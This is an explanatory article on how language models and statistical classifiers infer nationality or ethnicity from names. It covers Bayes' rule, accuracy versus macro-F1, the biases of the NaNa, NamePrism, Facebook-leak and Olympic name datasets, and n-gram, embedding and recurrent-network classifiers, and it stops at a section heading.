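# How language models infer nationality and origin from names, and the stereotypes that follow

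## What a name says about where someone is from

Name-based inference means guessing a person's nationality, country of origin or ethnicity from their name alone. Researchers have done it for decades, mostly because their records contain names but not origins. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it too, because they learn from enormous amounts of text in which names often appear near places. Users can ask a model where a name comes from, but a guess about origin can also shape its answers about other things, such as a recipe or a job application, and introduce stereotypes. Most published tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so their figures don't describe the models people use at the end of 2026.

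"Where someone is from" can mean their nationality, country of origin or ethnicity. Nationality is legal membership of a state. Country of origin is the country a person or their family comes from. Ethnicity is membership of a group with a shared ancestry, language or culture, which may live in one part of a country or across several countries. All three differed for the singer Freddie Mercury. He was a British national, born in 1946 in Zanzibar, off the coast of East Africa, to parents from India. Ethnically he was a Parsi, a member of a Zoroastrian community in India whose ancestors came from Persia. His birth name, Farrokh Bulsara, reflects part of this background: Farrokh is a Persian given name, and Bulsara refers to the town of Bulsar in Gujarat, in western India. Nothing in his birth name indicates Zanzibar or Britain, and his stage name reveals none of his background.

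Nationality is the hardest of the three to infer from a name, because it can change while the name stays the same. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, born in Berlin in 1919, became an American citizen in 1942 but kept the name Wolfgang. *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models* (AlNuaimi, Marti and colleagues, 2024), which cites his case, asked models for nationality and country of origin as separate items. The two answers differed for only 0.8% of names. A name alone gives a model little basis for distinguishing them, so readers should not take the word "nationality" in such output too literally. A name is an even less direct indicator of race. *Operationalizing racialized exposures in historical research on anti-Asian racism and health* notes that researchers often use surnames as a proxy for race, although surnames offer some insight into ethnicity or ancestral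 national origin rather than race.

### What carries the signal

A surname usually indicates where someone is from more clearly than a given name does. Kandt and Longley (2018), in *Ethnicity estimation using family naming practices*, compared names in the 2011 census of England and Wales with the ethnic group people chose for themselves. Nearly a third of given names did not clearly indicate any group, against 14% of surnames. Families hand surnames down, while parents choose given names by taste and fashion. But the given name matters a great deal when the surname is common in more than one place. Ye, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Nationality Classification Using Name Embeddings*, give the example of Lee, which is popular both in China (especially Hong Kong) and in the United Kingdom, so "Qiang Lee" and "John Lee" should lead to different guesses.

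Parts of a name, and the script it is written in, can also indicate origin. The ending -ovich marks a Slavic patronymic, a name formed from the father's, and -ez suggests a Spanish-speaking country. A name in Hangul, the Korean alphabet, very probably belongs to a Korean. The classifier that Ye and colleagues built relies on the script when no better evidence is available.

Many datasets hold names only in Latin letters, which removes the clue of the original script and leaves a weaker one, the choice of spelling. The Korean surname usually spelled Lee also appears as Yi and Rhee, and in North Korea as Ri, so a rarer spelling can be more informative than the common one. Spelling can also mislead, because a Ukrainian who publishes under the Russian form of a given name looks Russian. *Peculiarities of gender disambiguation and ordering of non-English authors' names* (2022), a study of Ukrainian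 economics journals, lists names with two English spellings, the first from the Ukrainian form and the second from the Russian: Mykola and Nikolay, Oleksandr and Aleksandr, Olena and Elena.

Governments have occasionally made names a stronger signal of origin. A 1934 reform in Turkey required surnames to have a meaning in Turkish. This made it easier to identify people of Turkish origin by name, as *Influence of Turkish origin on hematology reference intervals in the German population* did to study whether normal ranges for blood tests differ by origin.

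### What blurs it

Many names belong to several countries. Lee is a Chinese surname, the second most common surname in South Korea (14.7% of the population in 2015) and an unrelated English surname. Ivanov is among the most common surnames in both Russia and Bulgaria. The Andrey Ivanovs with encyclopedia entries include Soviet and Russian footballers, an Estonian-Russian writer and a Qatari-Bulgarian weightlifter who now goes by Nader Sufyan Abbas. Name endings can also be ambiguous. Inoshita (2026) points out in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* that -ovich cannot separate Russians from Ukrainians or Serbs.

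Empires and religions have spread names far beyond neighbouring countries. When Ye and colleagues measured how much African countries' names overlap, nearby countries mostly clustered together, but Angola on the west coast matched Mozambique on the east, both former Portuguese colonies. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, classified the name of Francis Zé, a Cameroonian, as French.

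Anyone who builds a surname list has to decide whether to include these shared names. In *Surname lists to identify South Asian and Chinese ethnicity from secondary data*, Shah, Chiu and colleagues (2010) wanted to find South Asian patients in the health records of Ontario, Canada. They kept only surnames that they judged uniquely South Asian, which ruled out names such as Khan, Ahmed and Fernandes. Of the people the list picked out, 89.3% described themselves as South Asian. But the list found only 50.4% of the South Asians in the survey they checked it against. The surnames left on it were mostly Hindu, Sikh and Sri Lankan, so it largely missed South Asian Muslims and Christians.

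Because of migration, a person's name can suggest a different nationality from the one they hold. Santokh Singh Matharu is Kenyan, and Carina Damm, whose surname looks German, is Brazilian. Ye and colleagues left the United States, Canada and Australia out of their data because these are countries of immigration.

People who take the surname of a spouse from another group can be misclassified, and most of them are women. Kandt and Longley found lower accuracy for married women than for married men, with the widest gaps among White Irish, Other White and Chinese people. The effect can be small. *Outcomes following percutaneous coronary intervention and coronary artery bypass grafting surgery*, a Canadian study of heart patients, reports that a list of Chinese surnames identifies 76.7% of Chinese women who never married and 73.2% of those who did.

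Many people in Hong Kong use an English first name with a Chinese surname, including John Lee, who became the city's chief executive in 2022. So even the contrast between Qiang Lee and John Lee is an unreliable guide to where someone is from.

### From a name to a probability

Since a name rarely settles the matter, the sensible output is a probability for each country. Bayes' rule gives it:

P(country | name) ∝ P(name | country) × P(country)

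The left side is the probability that someone with this name comes from a given country. The first term on the right is how common the name is in that country. The second is the prior, the assumed probability that someone comes from that country before their name is considered. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products of these two terms must be scaled to add up to 100% across all countries.

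Suppose 1 in 1,000 people in country A has a certain name, 1 in 100 people in country B has it, and nobody elsewhere does. If A supplies 50% of the people in a dataset and B supplies 2%, people with the name from A make up 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 of the dataset, and those from B make up 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. A person with the name then has a 5/7, or 71%, chance of being from A. If the two countries have equal weight instead, the prior cancels out, and the person has a 10/11, or 91%, chance of being from B.

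Both calculations use the same name and frequencies, but their answers differ because they concern different populations, and a prior that suits one will not suit another. Ye and colleagues had this problem with the United Kingdom and South Africa, which have populations of similar size. Their email and Twitter data held about ten times as many British names as South African ones, so they adjusted the prior when classifying people from the world at large.

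With the first prior, the best single guess for this name is always A. That guess is right for 71% of people with the name, but wrong for everyone from B. Real name datasets lean heavily towards a few countries, so B's position is common.

To combine a given name and a surname, Ye and colleagues multiply the two frequencies and the prior. If the person in the example also has a given name that is five times as common in B as in A, the odds move from 5:2 in favour of A to 5:10, which gives B a probability of 67%. The multiplication assumes that the two parts of a name are independent within each country. That assumption fails wherever a country has distinct communities. A Kenyan called Santokh is far more likely than other Kenyans to have the surname Matharu, so multiplying two small Kenyan frequencies makes the full name look much rarer in Kenya than it is.

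When combining the evidence from a given name and a surname, it is easy to count the prior, each group's share of the population, twice. Kandt and Longley illustrate their method with the name Shernette Aaron. In their tables, 81% of people with the surname Aaron call themselves White British and 6% Black Caribbean; for the given name Shernette, the figures are 7% and 84%. Multiplying these shares classifies the name as White British, by 0.057 to 0.050, while averaging them classifies it as Black Caribbean, by 0.45 to 0.44. But each share already reflects the size of the group, so multiplying two shares counts that size twice, and White British people made up 83% of the census against about 1% for Black Caribbeans. Bayes' rule corrects for this by dividing each product by the group's share of the population, which gives odds of about 70 to 1 for Black Caribbean.

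The prior also accounts for a gap in the Ontario list's accuracy. Among the people it flagged as South Asian, 95.2% of recent immigrants described themselves that way, but only 58.7% of the Canadian-born did. Shah and colleagues suggest marriage, mixed parentage and a weaker sense of belonging to the group as reasons, and all of these may play a part. But on their figures, only about 1 in 180 Canadian-born respondents was South Asian, and the list wrongly flags about 0.3% of people who are not South Asian. Even if the list worked as well for the Canadian-born as for the whole population, roughly half of the Canadian-born people it flagged would not be South Asian.

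### Scoring the guesses

To test a guesser, researchers compare its guesses with labels, the supposedly correct countries recorded in a dataset of names. Accuracy is the share of names for which the first guess matches the label. A well-known weakness of this measure is that it can reward a guesser that ignores the names. In a toy test of 100 names from three countries, for example, a guesser that always answers country A could score higher than one that considers each name, if most of the names are labelled A.

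| Country | Names in test | Always A: correct | Always A: F1 | Second guesser: times answered | Second guesser: correct | Second guesser: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 0.89 | 62 | 60 | 0.85 |
| B | 15 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 12 | 0.60 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Overall | 100 | accuracy 80% | macro-F1 0.30 | 100 | accuracy 76% | macro-F1 0.63 |

The first guesser wins on accuracy even though it ignores the names. The F1 score for each country combines precision P, the share of answers naming that country that are right, with recall R, the share of that country's names that the guesser finds, using the formula F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over countries, so C with its five names counts as much as A with its eighty, which reverses the ranking.

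This also happens with real data. AlNuaimi and colleagues tested models on Wikipedia names from 166 nationalities. Always answering "American" was 27% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be below 0.003. Kandt and Longley's census data show a similar gap, though they averaged the share of people classified correctly in each group instead of using F1. One version of their tool classified 99.5% of White British people correctly, but only 0.01% of White Irish people. Its overall score was 90% when weighted by population and 47% as a plain average over eleven groups. When they cut the weight of "White British" to a ninth, the White Irish figure rose to 22% and the population-weighted score fell by only two percentage points.

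Top-k accuracy (some papers call it Precision@k) counts a name as correct if its label is among the first k guesses. This is fairer for names like Lee, where a dataset records one country but several would be reasonable. It can also give high scores to guesses that ignore the name. In the toy test, answering "A, then B" every time scores 95% at k = 2.

### Who makes such guesses

Demographers use names to estimate the ethnic make-up of a population when a census or register lacks that information. Health researchers use them to look for differences in disease and treatment, and marketers use them to sort customers. Auditors checking whether a hiring tool treats groups equally often have the applicants' names but no record of their origins. Many of these people use ready-made services. *The Legibility Gap* (2026), a study of how gender equity measures play out across cultures, used the commercial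 service Nationalize.io to infer origin from authors' surnames. The service returns a ranked list of countries with probabilities, and the researchers kept the top country and its probability.

A language model can infer where someone is from even when nobody set out to make that inference. A name in an email signature, a CV or a user profile is part of the model's input, and it can affect the output like any other word. One result is cultural presumption, in which the model tailors its answer to a single culture because of the user's name, even though the user never mentioned that culture.

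## The name datasets and whom they leave out

Researchers need names paired with countries to build or test a system that guesses nationality or origin from names. No register lists everyone in the world by name and nationality, so they collect names from sources that also give a country, such as encyclopedia entries, academic papers, social media accounts and Olympic results. The source determines what the country label means and which people are missing.

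### How NaNa labels a name

NaNa, the dataset Inoshita used to test GPT-4.1-mini, comes from Wikipedia. Park explains the method in *name2nat*, a 2020 Python package that predicts nationality from a name. Park started from a full copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 June 2020. Wikipedia pages end with a list of categories, which for a person usually includes the year of birth, such as "1946 births". Park treated every page with a "births" category as a person and took the page's title as the name. Park then labelled each name with the nationality word that occurred most often in the page's categories, so a musician listed under "English pianists", "English male singers" and "American record producers" would be labelled English.

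This gave Park 1,112,902 names and 173 labels with little effort. The names are page titles, which use the name a person is best known by, so Freddie Mercury appears under his stage name. People whose year of birth is unknown are missing, because Wikipedia puts them in a category with different wording. The labels follow how Wikipedia's editors describe people, which may depend on their citizenship, the team they played for or the group they belong to. NaNa has Basque, Breton, Catalan, Tamil and Tibetan labels alongside French and Indian ones. It also has English, Welsh and British labels, so two people from the same street in London can be labeled differently.

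Park publishes the number of names under each label. These are the counts for the training portion, which is 80% of the total:

| Labels | Training names | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American | 241,772 | 27.2% |
| English, British, Australian, Canadian, Irish and Welsh | 214,883 | 24.1% |
| Rest of Europe (39 labels) | 243,072 | 27.3% |
| Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific islands (84 labels) | 164,362 | 18.5% |
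| Africa (43 labels) | 26,159 | 2.9% |
| Total | 890,248 | 100% |

Seven labels for mainly English-speaking countries make up 51% of the names. India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people, but only 2.5% of the names are Indian and 1.1% Chinese. Nigerian names are 0.5% of the total and Indonesian names 0.3%. Canada has more names than all of Africa. Lao has 26 names for training, three for validation and four for testing.

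Some of this skew would exist in any language. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, examined the records of 6.5 million people in Wikidata, the database that stores facts for Wikipedia's language editions. Western Europe and North America have 14% of the world's population but about 53% of the citizenship statements. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025) shows a similar skew in earlier centuries. It counted 237,000 people born between 1100 and 1900 who have pages in at least two language editions, and 77.9% of them lived in Europe or North America.

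The English edition seems to make the skew worse. The United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Austria and Norway account for 61% of the names in NaNa. Indonesia has the fifth-largest share of Wikidata's citizenship statements, at 4.1%, more than ten times its share of NaNa. The comparison is rough because only 38% of the people in Wikidata have a citizenship statement.

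The people in these records are also unrepresentative of their own countries. Women make up 28.7% of the people whose gender Wikidata records. Of the birthplaces that Kronk could classify, 2.5% were rural, compared with a global baseline of 27.4%. NaNa doesn't record gender or birthplace, but if it resembles Wikidata, most of its names for any country belong to men from towns and cities.

### Missing and merged nationalities

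NaNa has no label for Spanish, Swedish, Polish, Turkish, Swiss, Scottish, South African, Croatian, Icelandic, Sri Lankan, Zimbabwean or New Zealand names. English Wikipedia has thousands of biographies of Spaniards and Swedes, so the keyword search must have missed them.

Park doesn't list the keywords, but the labels give some indication of what they were. Some are nouns for a person instead of adjectives: "Dane" has 32 training names, "Finn" 68, "Turk" 79, "Serb" 44 and "Slovene" 88. Wikipedia's categories use the adjective, as in "Danish composers", so a search for "Dane" finds almost nobody. The CIA's *Nationality* list gives both a noun and an adjective for each country's citizens, but for many countries, including Afghanistan, Albania and Algeria, they are the same word, so the choice makes no difference. Every label in NaNa is also a single word, which would explain why South African,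 Sri Lankan and New Zealand are absent. Neither pattern explains the absence of Swiss and Zimbabwean.

Some of the missing people are probably in the dataset under another label. A Scot with several "British" categories would be labelled British, and a Spaniard from Bilbao could be labelled Basque. More seriously, if "Swedish" wasn't a keyword, a Swede in the category "Swedish people of Norwegian descent" could be labelled Norwegian, because "Norwegian" would be the only nationality word recognised there.

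Searching for single words can also merge countries. North and South Koreans share the label "Korean". "Guinean" may include people from Papua New Guinea and Guinea-Bissau, since the word appears in "Papua New Guinean" and "Bissau-Guinean" and neither country has its own label. This is an inference from the counts: "Guinean" has 584 training names, while neighbouring Mali has 385 despite its larger population. Anyone could test it by reading the names, which Park has made available. By contrast, "Congolese" has only 35 training names for two countries with more than 100 million people between them, presumably because Wikipedia's categories write out "Democratic Republic of the Congo".

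A tool that learned its labels from NaNa can't correctly label a Spaniard or a Pole, however clear the name is. Turkey, South Africa, Spain, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland together have about 250 million people, and only the Turks have even a token label. But these gaps make a test on NaNa's own names easier. A guesser never has to tell a Mexican from a Spaniard, and it can answer "Norwegian" for almost any Scandinavian name because there are hardly any competing labels.

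### Cutting NaNa down to 99 labels

Inoshita made a more even benchmark out of NaNa's training names, dropping every label with fewer than 500 names and keeping a random 800 for every label with more than that. The result has 75,345 names and 99 labels. Applying the same rule to Park's table gives exactly this total. Eighty labels have 800 names each, and the other 19 range from 500 (Honduran) to 778 (Afghan) and add up to 11,345:

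80 × 800 + 11,345 = 75,345

The 74 labels that fell below the floor held only 1.5% of the names, but they included 27 of the 43 African labels, such as those for Sudan, Mozambique and Madagascar. The labels for Yemen and Cambodia also fell below it. The remaining 99 labels don't represent 99 separate countries, because they include English, Welsh, British, Basque, Catalan and Tamil. When Inoshita reused the benchmark in a second study, the instructions listed the 99 permitted answers, so the model couldn't offer "Spanish" as an alternative.

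The 99 labels are also grouped into 14 regions, which Inoshita uses to check whether a wrong answer is at least close. "Northern Europe" contains a single label, which must be Norwegian, the only Nordic one with enough names. "Guinean" has 84 names more than the minimum, so Guinea would not have qualified on its own if 85 or more of the label's names belong to people from elsewhere. The region counts show that the label is grouped under Africa. If it does contain Papua New Guineans, a model that correctly placed one of them in Oceania would be marked wrong.

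The cap of 800 cuts American names from 27% of the data to about 1%, and Malta, with 663 names, counts for nearly as much as India. A score on this benchmark therefore measures performance on a population drawn about equally from every listed country, unlike any company's customers or job applicants. Accuracy and macro-F1 also tend to be close when all labels are about the same size, even if a model does much worse on some countries than others. Inoshita takes the closeness of the two scores as a sign that language models perform fairly evenly across countries, but the design of the benchmark would produce much of it anyway.

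One name in ten is reserved for testing, which gives 80 test names for most labels and 50 for the smallest. Results for a single country are therefore rough. If a model gets 60 of 80 names right, its accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way. At the same accuracy, the margin with 50 names is about twelve points. Every test name is also the title of a Wikipedia article, so a language model may have been trained on text about the person.

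To compare common and rare nationalities, Inoshita divided the labels into three groups of 33 by their number of names: head, mid and tail. The head has 800 names per nationality, as the paper says, but the tail averages 683 rather than the paper's figure of around 500. Only 19 labels have fewer than 800 names, so the other 14 in the tail must have 800 as well. It is unclear how the 80 labels tied at 800 were divided among the groups. Inoshita's chart of the "top 15" nationalities includes Chilean and Belarusian, which are far from the top in Park's table, so the order may be arbitrary. A gap between head and tail accuracy on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence about rare nationalities, the rarest of which had already been excluded.

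### Labels from employers, accounts and teams

Other datasets get their names from outside Wikipedia. *NameBERT* (Ming, Shi and Hu, 2026) used the Open Academic Graph, a database of more than 130 million publications and 35 million authors. The *First and Last Name Database* (philipperemy, 2018), a Python library usually called names-dataset, now draws on a leak of 533 million Facebook accounts. Ye and colleagues built their nationality classifier, NamePrism, from private email data and Twitter profiles. *Name Nationality Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017) took athletes' names from the official Olympic website.

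| Dataset | Size | What the label records | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaNa (Park) | 1.11 million names, 173 labels | Most frequent nationality word in a person's Wikipedia categories | People without an English Wikipedia page; nearly all Spaniards, Swedes, Poles, Turks and South Africans |
| Open Academic Graph (Ming and colleagues) | 1.34 million names, 99 countries | Country of the author's institution | People outside academia; authors with institutions in several countries |
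| names-dataset (philipperemy) | 492 million records, 106 countries | Country code of a leaked Facebook account | People not on Facebook; all of Pakistan, Vietnam, Thailand, Ukraine, Kenya and Australia |
| NamePrism (Ye and colleagues) | 74 million names, 118 countries in 39 groups | Country attached to an email account or Twitter profile | The United States, Canada and Australia; few people from Central Asia or the Maghreb |
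| Olympic athletes (Lee and colleagues) | 17,721 names, 127 labels | Team the athlete competed for | Everyone except Olympians; 18 countries have one name each |

The academic data labels people by the country where they work. Affiliations often end with a comma and a country, as in "University of Oxford, UK", so Ming and colleagues extracted whatever followed the last comma and matched it against country names, including abbreviations and native forms such as Deutschland. They then removed authors with institutions in more than one country. This excludes many migrants, but not those who moved before they first published, so a Chinese citizen who has only published from an American university is labelled American.

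Ming and colleagues argue that this noise is limited because only about 1.2% of the names appear under two or more countries. But that figure doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because a researcher with a rare name and a foreign employer has a misleading label even if no one else in the data shares the name. Initials are a separate problem. "Y. Wang" appears under 14 countries, with China accounting for 56.5% of the cases, and 12.4% of the American entries have an abbreviated given name.

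Academics are also older than the general population and publish under formal names. Ming and colleagues compared the given names of US-based authors with American baby-name records from 1954 to 1999. Paul and George were about as common among the authors as in the records, while Ashley appeared 23% as often as expected and Brittany 12%. Bob and Dick hardly appeared, because people who use those names publish as Robert and Richard.

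This dataset also has 99 countries, but they differ from the 99 labels in Inoshita's benchmark. Ten of its countries, including Bhutan and North Korea, have fewer than 50 verified names. To fill such gaps, Ming and colleagues had GPT-5 write up to 5,000 plausible names for each of 57 countries. Invented names give a classifier more training data, but they reflect what GPT-5 associates with a country. A test on them partly measures agreement with GPT-5, which is why Ming and colleagues call their fully synthetic test set a stress test rather than a stand-in for real use.

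The Facebook data covers the countries that NaNa lost, including Spain, Sweden, Poland, Turkey, Switzerland and South Africa, and it has names in both Arabic and Latin script. The countries it lacks were missing from the leak. Its country labels are weak evidence of nationality. The most common male first name that philipperemy lists for the United States is Jose, ahead of David and Michael, which makes sense because the account holders include immigrants and their children. Facebook names can also be nicknames or inventions. The library gives Egypt as the most likely country for the first name "White". Mainland China blocks Facebook, so the Chinese records are unlikely to be typical of Chinese people. Each record belongs to a real person who never agreed to its release. The library's documentation discusses whether lists of names fall under copyright, but that doesn't settle the question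 of privacy.

Most of NamePrism's data were names from email, which nobody outside the project can inspect. For countries with few email users, Ye and colleagues collected the names of regional celebrities' followers on Twitter. Nine million profiles had a usable name and a location, but the locations were worded in about 1.5 million different ways. The researchers looked up the most common tenth of these wordings with Google Maps, which gave them six million labelled names but left out people who described their location in an unusual way. Coverage in their results was still uneven, with 3.1 million names for the Spanish-speaking group, 47,000 for the Maghreb, 3,000 for Central Asia and 1,000 for Cambodia.

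NamePrism avoids one problem in the Wikipedia data because Ye and colleagues put the Spanish-speaking countries, whose names overlap heavily, in one group. Inoshita's benchmark keeps Argentine and Uruguayan separate and counts confusing them as an error, although a name may contain nothing that distinguishes them. But because of the grouping, NamePrism can't identify which Spanish-speaking country is most likely.

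The most frequent label in the Olympic data is the USSR, which dissolved in 1991 and whose teams included Russians, Ukrainians, Georgians and Estonians. Germany appears under several labels, including "Federal Republic of Germany" and "United Team of Germany". To test guesses of ethnicity as well, Lee and colleagues gave athletes the majority ethnicity of their country wherever one group made up more than half the population. This rule applied to 44 countries, and it gave every athlete from a minority in those countries the wrong ethnicity.

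### GPT-4o as a judge of labels

Because an employer's country is an indirect label, Ming and colleagues checked a sample of their academic data with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by asking whether each name was reasonably common in the country paired with it. GPT-4o accepted 84% of the pairs overall, about 95% for East Asian countries and about 60% for African ones. Ming and colleagues conclude that most of the labels are plausible, with some noise.

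The low figure for Africa could mean that many of the labels are wrong, for example because African universities employ foreign researchers. But GPT-4o may also be a poor judge of African names and reject the English, French or Portuguese ones as foreign, the mistake GPT-4.1-mini made with Francis Zé. The acceptance rate depends on both:

acceptance rate = q × s + (1 − q) × f

Here q is the share of labels that are correct, s is the share of correct labels that GPT-4o accepts, and f is the share of wrong labels that it accepts. The acceptance rate alone can't determine these three values. For example, GPT-4o would accept 60% of the pairs if it were a perfect judge (s = 1, f = 0) and 60% of the labels were correct. It would also accept 60% if every label were correct and it rejected 40% of genuine African names, or if 80% of the labels were correct and it accepted 70% of those and 20% of the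 wrong ones.

The same goes for the 95% in East Asia. The label for a Malaysian or American called Wei Zhang who works in Beijing is wrong as a nationality, but GPT-4o would surely accept it.

The instructions to GPT-4o also differed between countries. For countries with distinctive naming conventions, it was told to accept only names clearly characteristic of the country. For countries that Ming and colleagues considered multicultural, it could accept any name that someone there could plausibly have. Because the second rule is more lenient, acceptance rates aren't comparable between the two groups, and even the ranking of regions is uncertain.

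Researchers could separate the two explanations by first measuring how well GPT-4o judges country labels for African names. They could give it names with the correct countries, taken from citizenship records, to find s, the rate at which it accepts correct labels. They could then give it the same names with deliberately wrong countries to find f, the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the instructions stayed the same, the share of correct labels would be q = (acceptance rate − f) / (s − f).

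Ming and colleagues also used GPT-4o's check of the labels to build a second, cleaner test set with up to 1,000 accepted names per country. Filtering removes wrong labels, but it also removes people whose names are unusual for their country. Santokh Singh Matharu, for example, is correctly labelled Kenyan but would probably fail the check. The filtered test therefore favours any system that associates names with countries much as GPT-4o does. Ming and colleagues report on both the filtered and unfiltered names, so readers can see how much filtering changes the results.

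## Classifiers trained on the spelling of names

Researchers can use a list of names paired with countries to train a classifier, a program that learns from these examples to predict the country of a name it hasn't seen. Most new names aren't on the list, so many classifiers break names into short strings of letters, which turn up again in unfamiliar names.

### From letters to a country

These strings are called character n-grams, where n is the number of characters. Treeratpituk and Giles (2012), in *Name-Ethnicity Classification and Ethnicity-Sensitive Name Matching*, used them to build EthnicSeer, which sorts names into 12 groups such as Spanish, Indian and Korean. EthnicSeer first turns "Pedro López" into "$pedro$ +lopez+", where the symbols mark the start and end of each word and distinguish the surname from the given name. It then takes every run of two, three or four characters in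 each word. The runs of two in the given name are $p, pe, ed, dr, ro and o$, and the whole name yields 30 strings. The markers help because a "v" is a strong sign of a Russian name only at the end of a surname.

Some strings occur in so many names that they are almost useless as evidence. A common remedy, called tf-idf, multiplies the number of times a string occurs in the name by log(N/m), where N is the number of training names and m is the number that contain the string. A linear classifier then keeps one weight per string for each country. To score a country, it multiplies each string's value by that country's weight and adds up the results. Here is a made-up example for "Pedro Lopez" with 60,000 training names and only three of the strings:

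| String | Training names containing it | Value | Weight for Spain | Weight for Portugal | Weight for Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ped | 300 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| ez+ | 3,000 | 3.0 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| r | 40,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Score | | | 4.9 | 0.9 | −3.1 |

The surname's ending makes Spain the top prediction. The Portuguese form, Lopes, changes only six of EthnicSeer's 30 strings, but a classifier trained on enough Portuguese names will give "es+" a weight that favours Portugal.

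EthnicSeer uses logistic regression, which turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In the example this gives Spain 98%. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible, with a penalty for large weights so that a string seen in two or three names doesn't count for too much. A support vector machine (SVM) also adds up weighted strings, but it is trained to find the weights that separate each country's names from all the others by the widest margin.

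EthnicSeer was 85% accurate on Wikipedia names it hadn't trained on. Its most informative strings include "bh" for Indian names, "sch" for German, "tsu" for Japanese and "nh" for Vietnamese. Treeratpituk and Giles also gave it codes for how each name sounds, but most of the top features were spellings. Without accent marks, accuracy fell only slightly, to 83%. The classifier did best on Japanese names, with an F1 of 0.96, and worst on Middle Eastern names, at 0.79. It mostly confused Middle Eastern names with Indian ones, which Treeratpituk and Giles attributed to India's large Muslim population.

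### NamePrism and email contacts

Spelling helps little with names written in Chinese characters, or with rare names whose spelling could fit many origins. For NamePrism, Ye and colleagues therefore also used email contact lists. People tend to write to others of similar background, a pattern called homophily, so names in the same contact list often share an origin. They took 57 million contact lists from an email company, ranked the contacts in each by how recently and how often the account holder had been in touch with them, and kept the top ones.

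They then used these lists to learn name embeddings. An embedding represents each given name or surname as a vector, here a list of 100 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Ye and Skiena (2019), in *The Secret Lives of Names?*, give the quantity that training maximises. For a name n and another name m from the same list, it is

log σ(vₙ · vₘ) + Σ log σ(−vₙ · vᵣ)

Here v is a name's vector, the dot product is large when two vectors point the same way, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The sum runs over randomly drawn names r, ten in the experiments. The first term pulls together names that appear on the same list, and the second pushes random pairs apart. Training uses no country labels, but names of similar origin end up close together. In a version that Ye and Skiena trained on Twitter data, the nearest names to Mohammad are Abdul, Ahmad, Hassan and Ahmed, and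 the nearest to Dario are Giovanni, Luigi, Francesco and Claudio.

The embeddings separate groups less well when the groups share names. Ye and colleagues checked American surnames against census data. For surnames held mostly by White people, the nearest neighbour was also a mostly White surname 94% of the time. For Black surnames the figure was 59%, far above the 3% expected by chance. The researchers attribute the overlap to the names that Black people took on during slavery.

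To classify a name, NamePrism multiplies the two name frequencies and the prior, a method called naive Bayes. The labelled data had reliable counts for about a million given names and surnames, while the embeddings covered four million. For a name without a reliable count, NamePrism uses the embeddings to find its nearest neighbours among the counted names and averages their probabilities of belonging to each group. It then uses Bayes' rule to convert the average into a frequency. Averaging the neighbours' frequencies directly worked less well, because two names with the same origin can differ greatly in popularity. NamePrism uses spelling only if neither part of the name has a count or an embedding. It then uses the first or last three to five letters and, failing that, the script.

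NamePrism classifies names in steps, from broad regions down to 39 groups. Ye and colleagues reported an average F1 of 0.81, weighting each group by its number of names, but the unweighted average of the published group scores is about 0.63. The F1 was 0.93 for Chinese names, 0.16 for Cambodian names and 0.15 for names from the Maghreb.

Whether NamePrism beat EthnicSeer depended on the test data. On ten groups of names from email and Twitter, NamePrism had a weighted F1 of 0.83 and EthnicSeer 0.57. On Wikipedia names, EthnicSeer scored 0.75 and NamePrism 0.70. Each did better on the kind of data it was trained on. NamePrism beat an older system, described in *Name-ethnicity classification from open sources* (Ambekar, Ward and colleagues, 2009), on both kinds of data. The older system used hidden Markov models, which estimate how likely each group is to produce a given sequence of letters.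 Over 13 groups, NamePrism scored 0.65 against the older system's 0.49 on Wikipedia names, and 0.80 against 0.36 on email and Twitter names.

The email embeddings belong to the company, so other researchers can't inspect them. Ye and Skiena built a public replacement from Twitter with less than half as much data, and its weighted F1 was 0.79. They also found some support for the homophily premise. When they removed celebrities from the lists of accounts people follow, the share of surnames whose neighbours belonged to the same ethnic group rose from 68% to 72%. According to NamePrism's website, more than 200 research projects had used the tool by June 2019.

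### Reading letters in order

An n-gram classifier treats a name as an unordered collection of strings. A recurrent neural network processes it one character at a time, updating a list of numbers that summarises all the characters so far. It can therefore learn patterns longer than four letters, or a link between the start of a given name and the end of a surname. Simple versions lose information about early letters, so most researchers use designs with gates that control how much of the old summary is kept at each step. The long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) are the best known.

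Park's name2nat uses a GRU that reads each name in both directions. On names from the NaNa dataset that were kept out of training, its first guess matched the labeled nationality for 55.1%, and its first five guesses included it for 86.8%. It assigns "Kyubyong Park" a 99.9% probability of being Korean, but "Yamamoto Yu" only a 71% probability of being Japanese, with Taiwanese second at 13%.

In *Name Nationality Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lee and colleagues compared an LSTM with logistic regression that used EthnicSeer's features. On raw Olympic names, the LSTM scored 51.9% and logistic regression 44.1%. The researchers then lowercased the names, removed nicknames and stray punctuation, marked the surnames and dropped the rarest countries. This narrowed the scores to 51.4% and 49.3%, a difference that could be largely chance with 3,530 test names. When the models predicted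 ethnic group from the cleaned data, logistic regression was slightly ahead, at 82.5% against 81.7%. Much of the LSTM's advantage therefore seems to have come from handling untidy data better.

### Six classifiers on the 99-label benchmark

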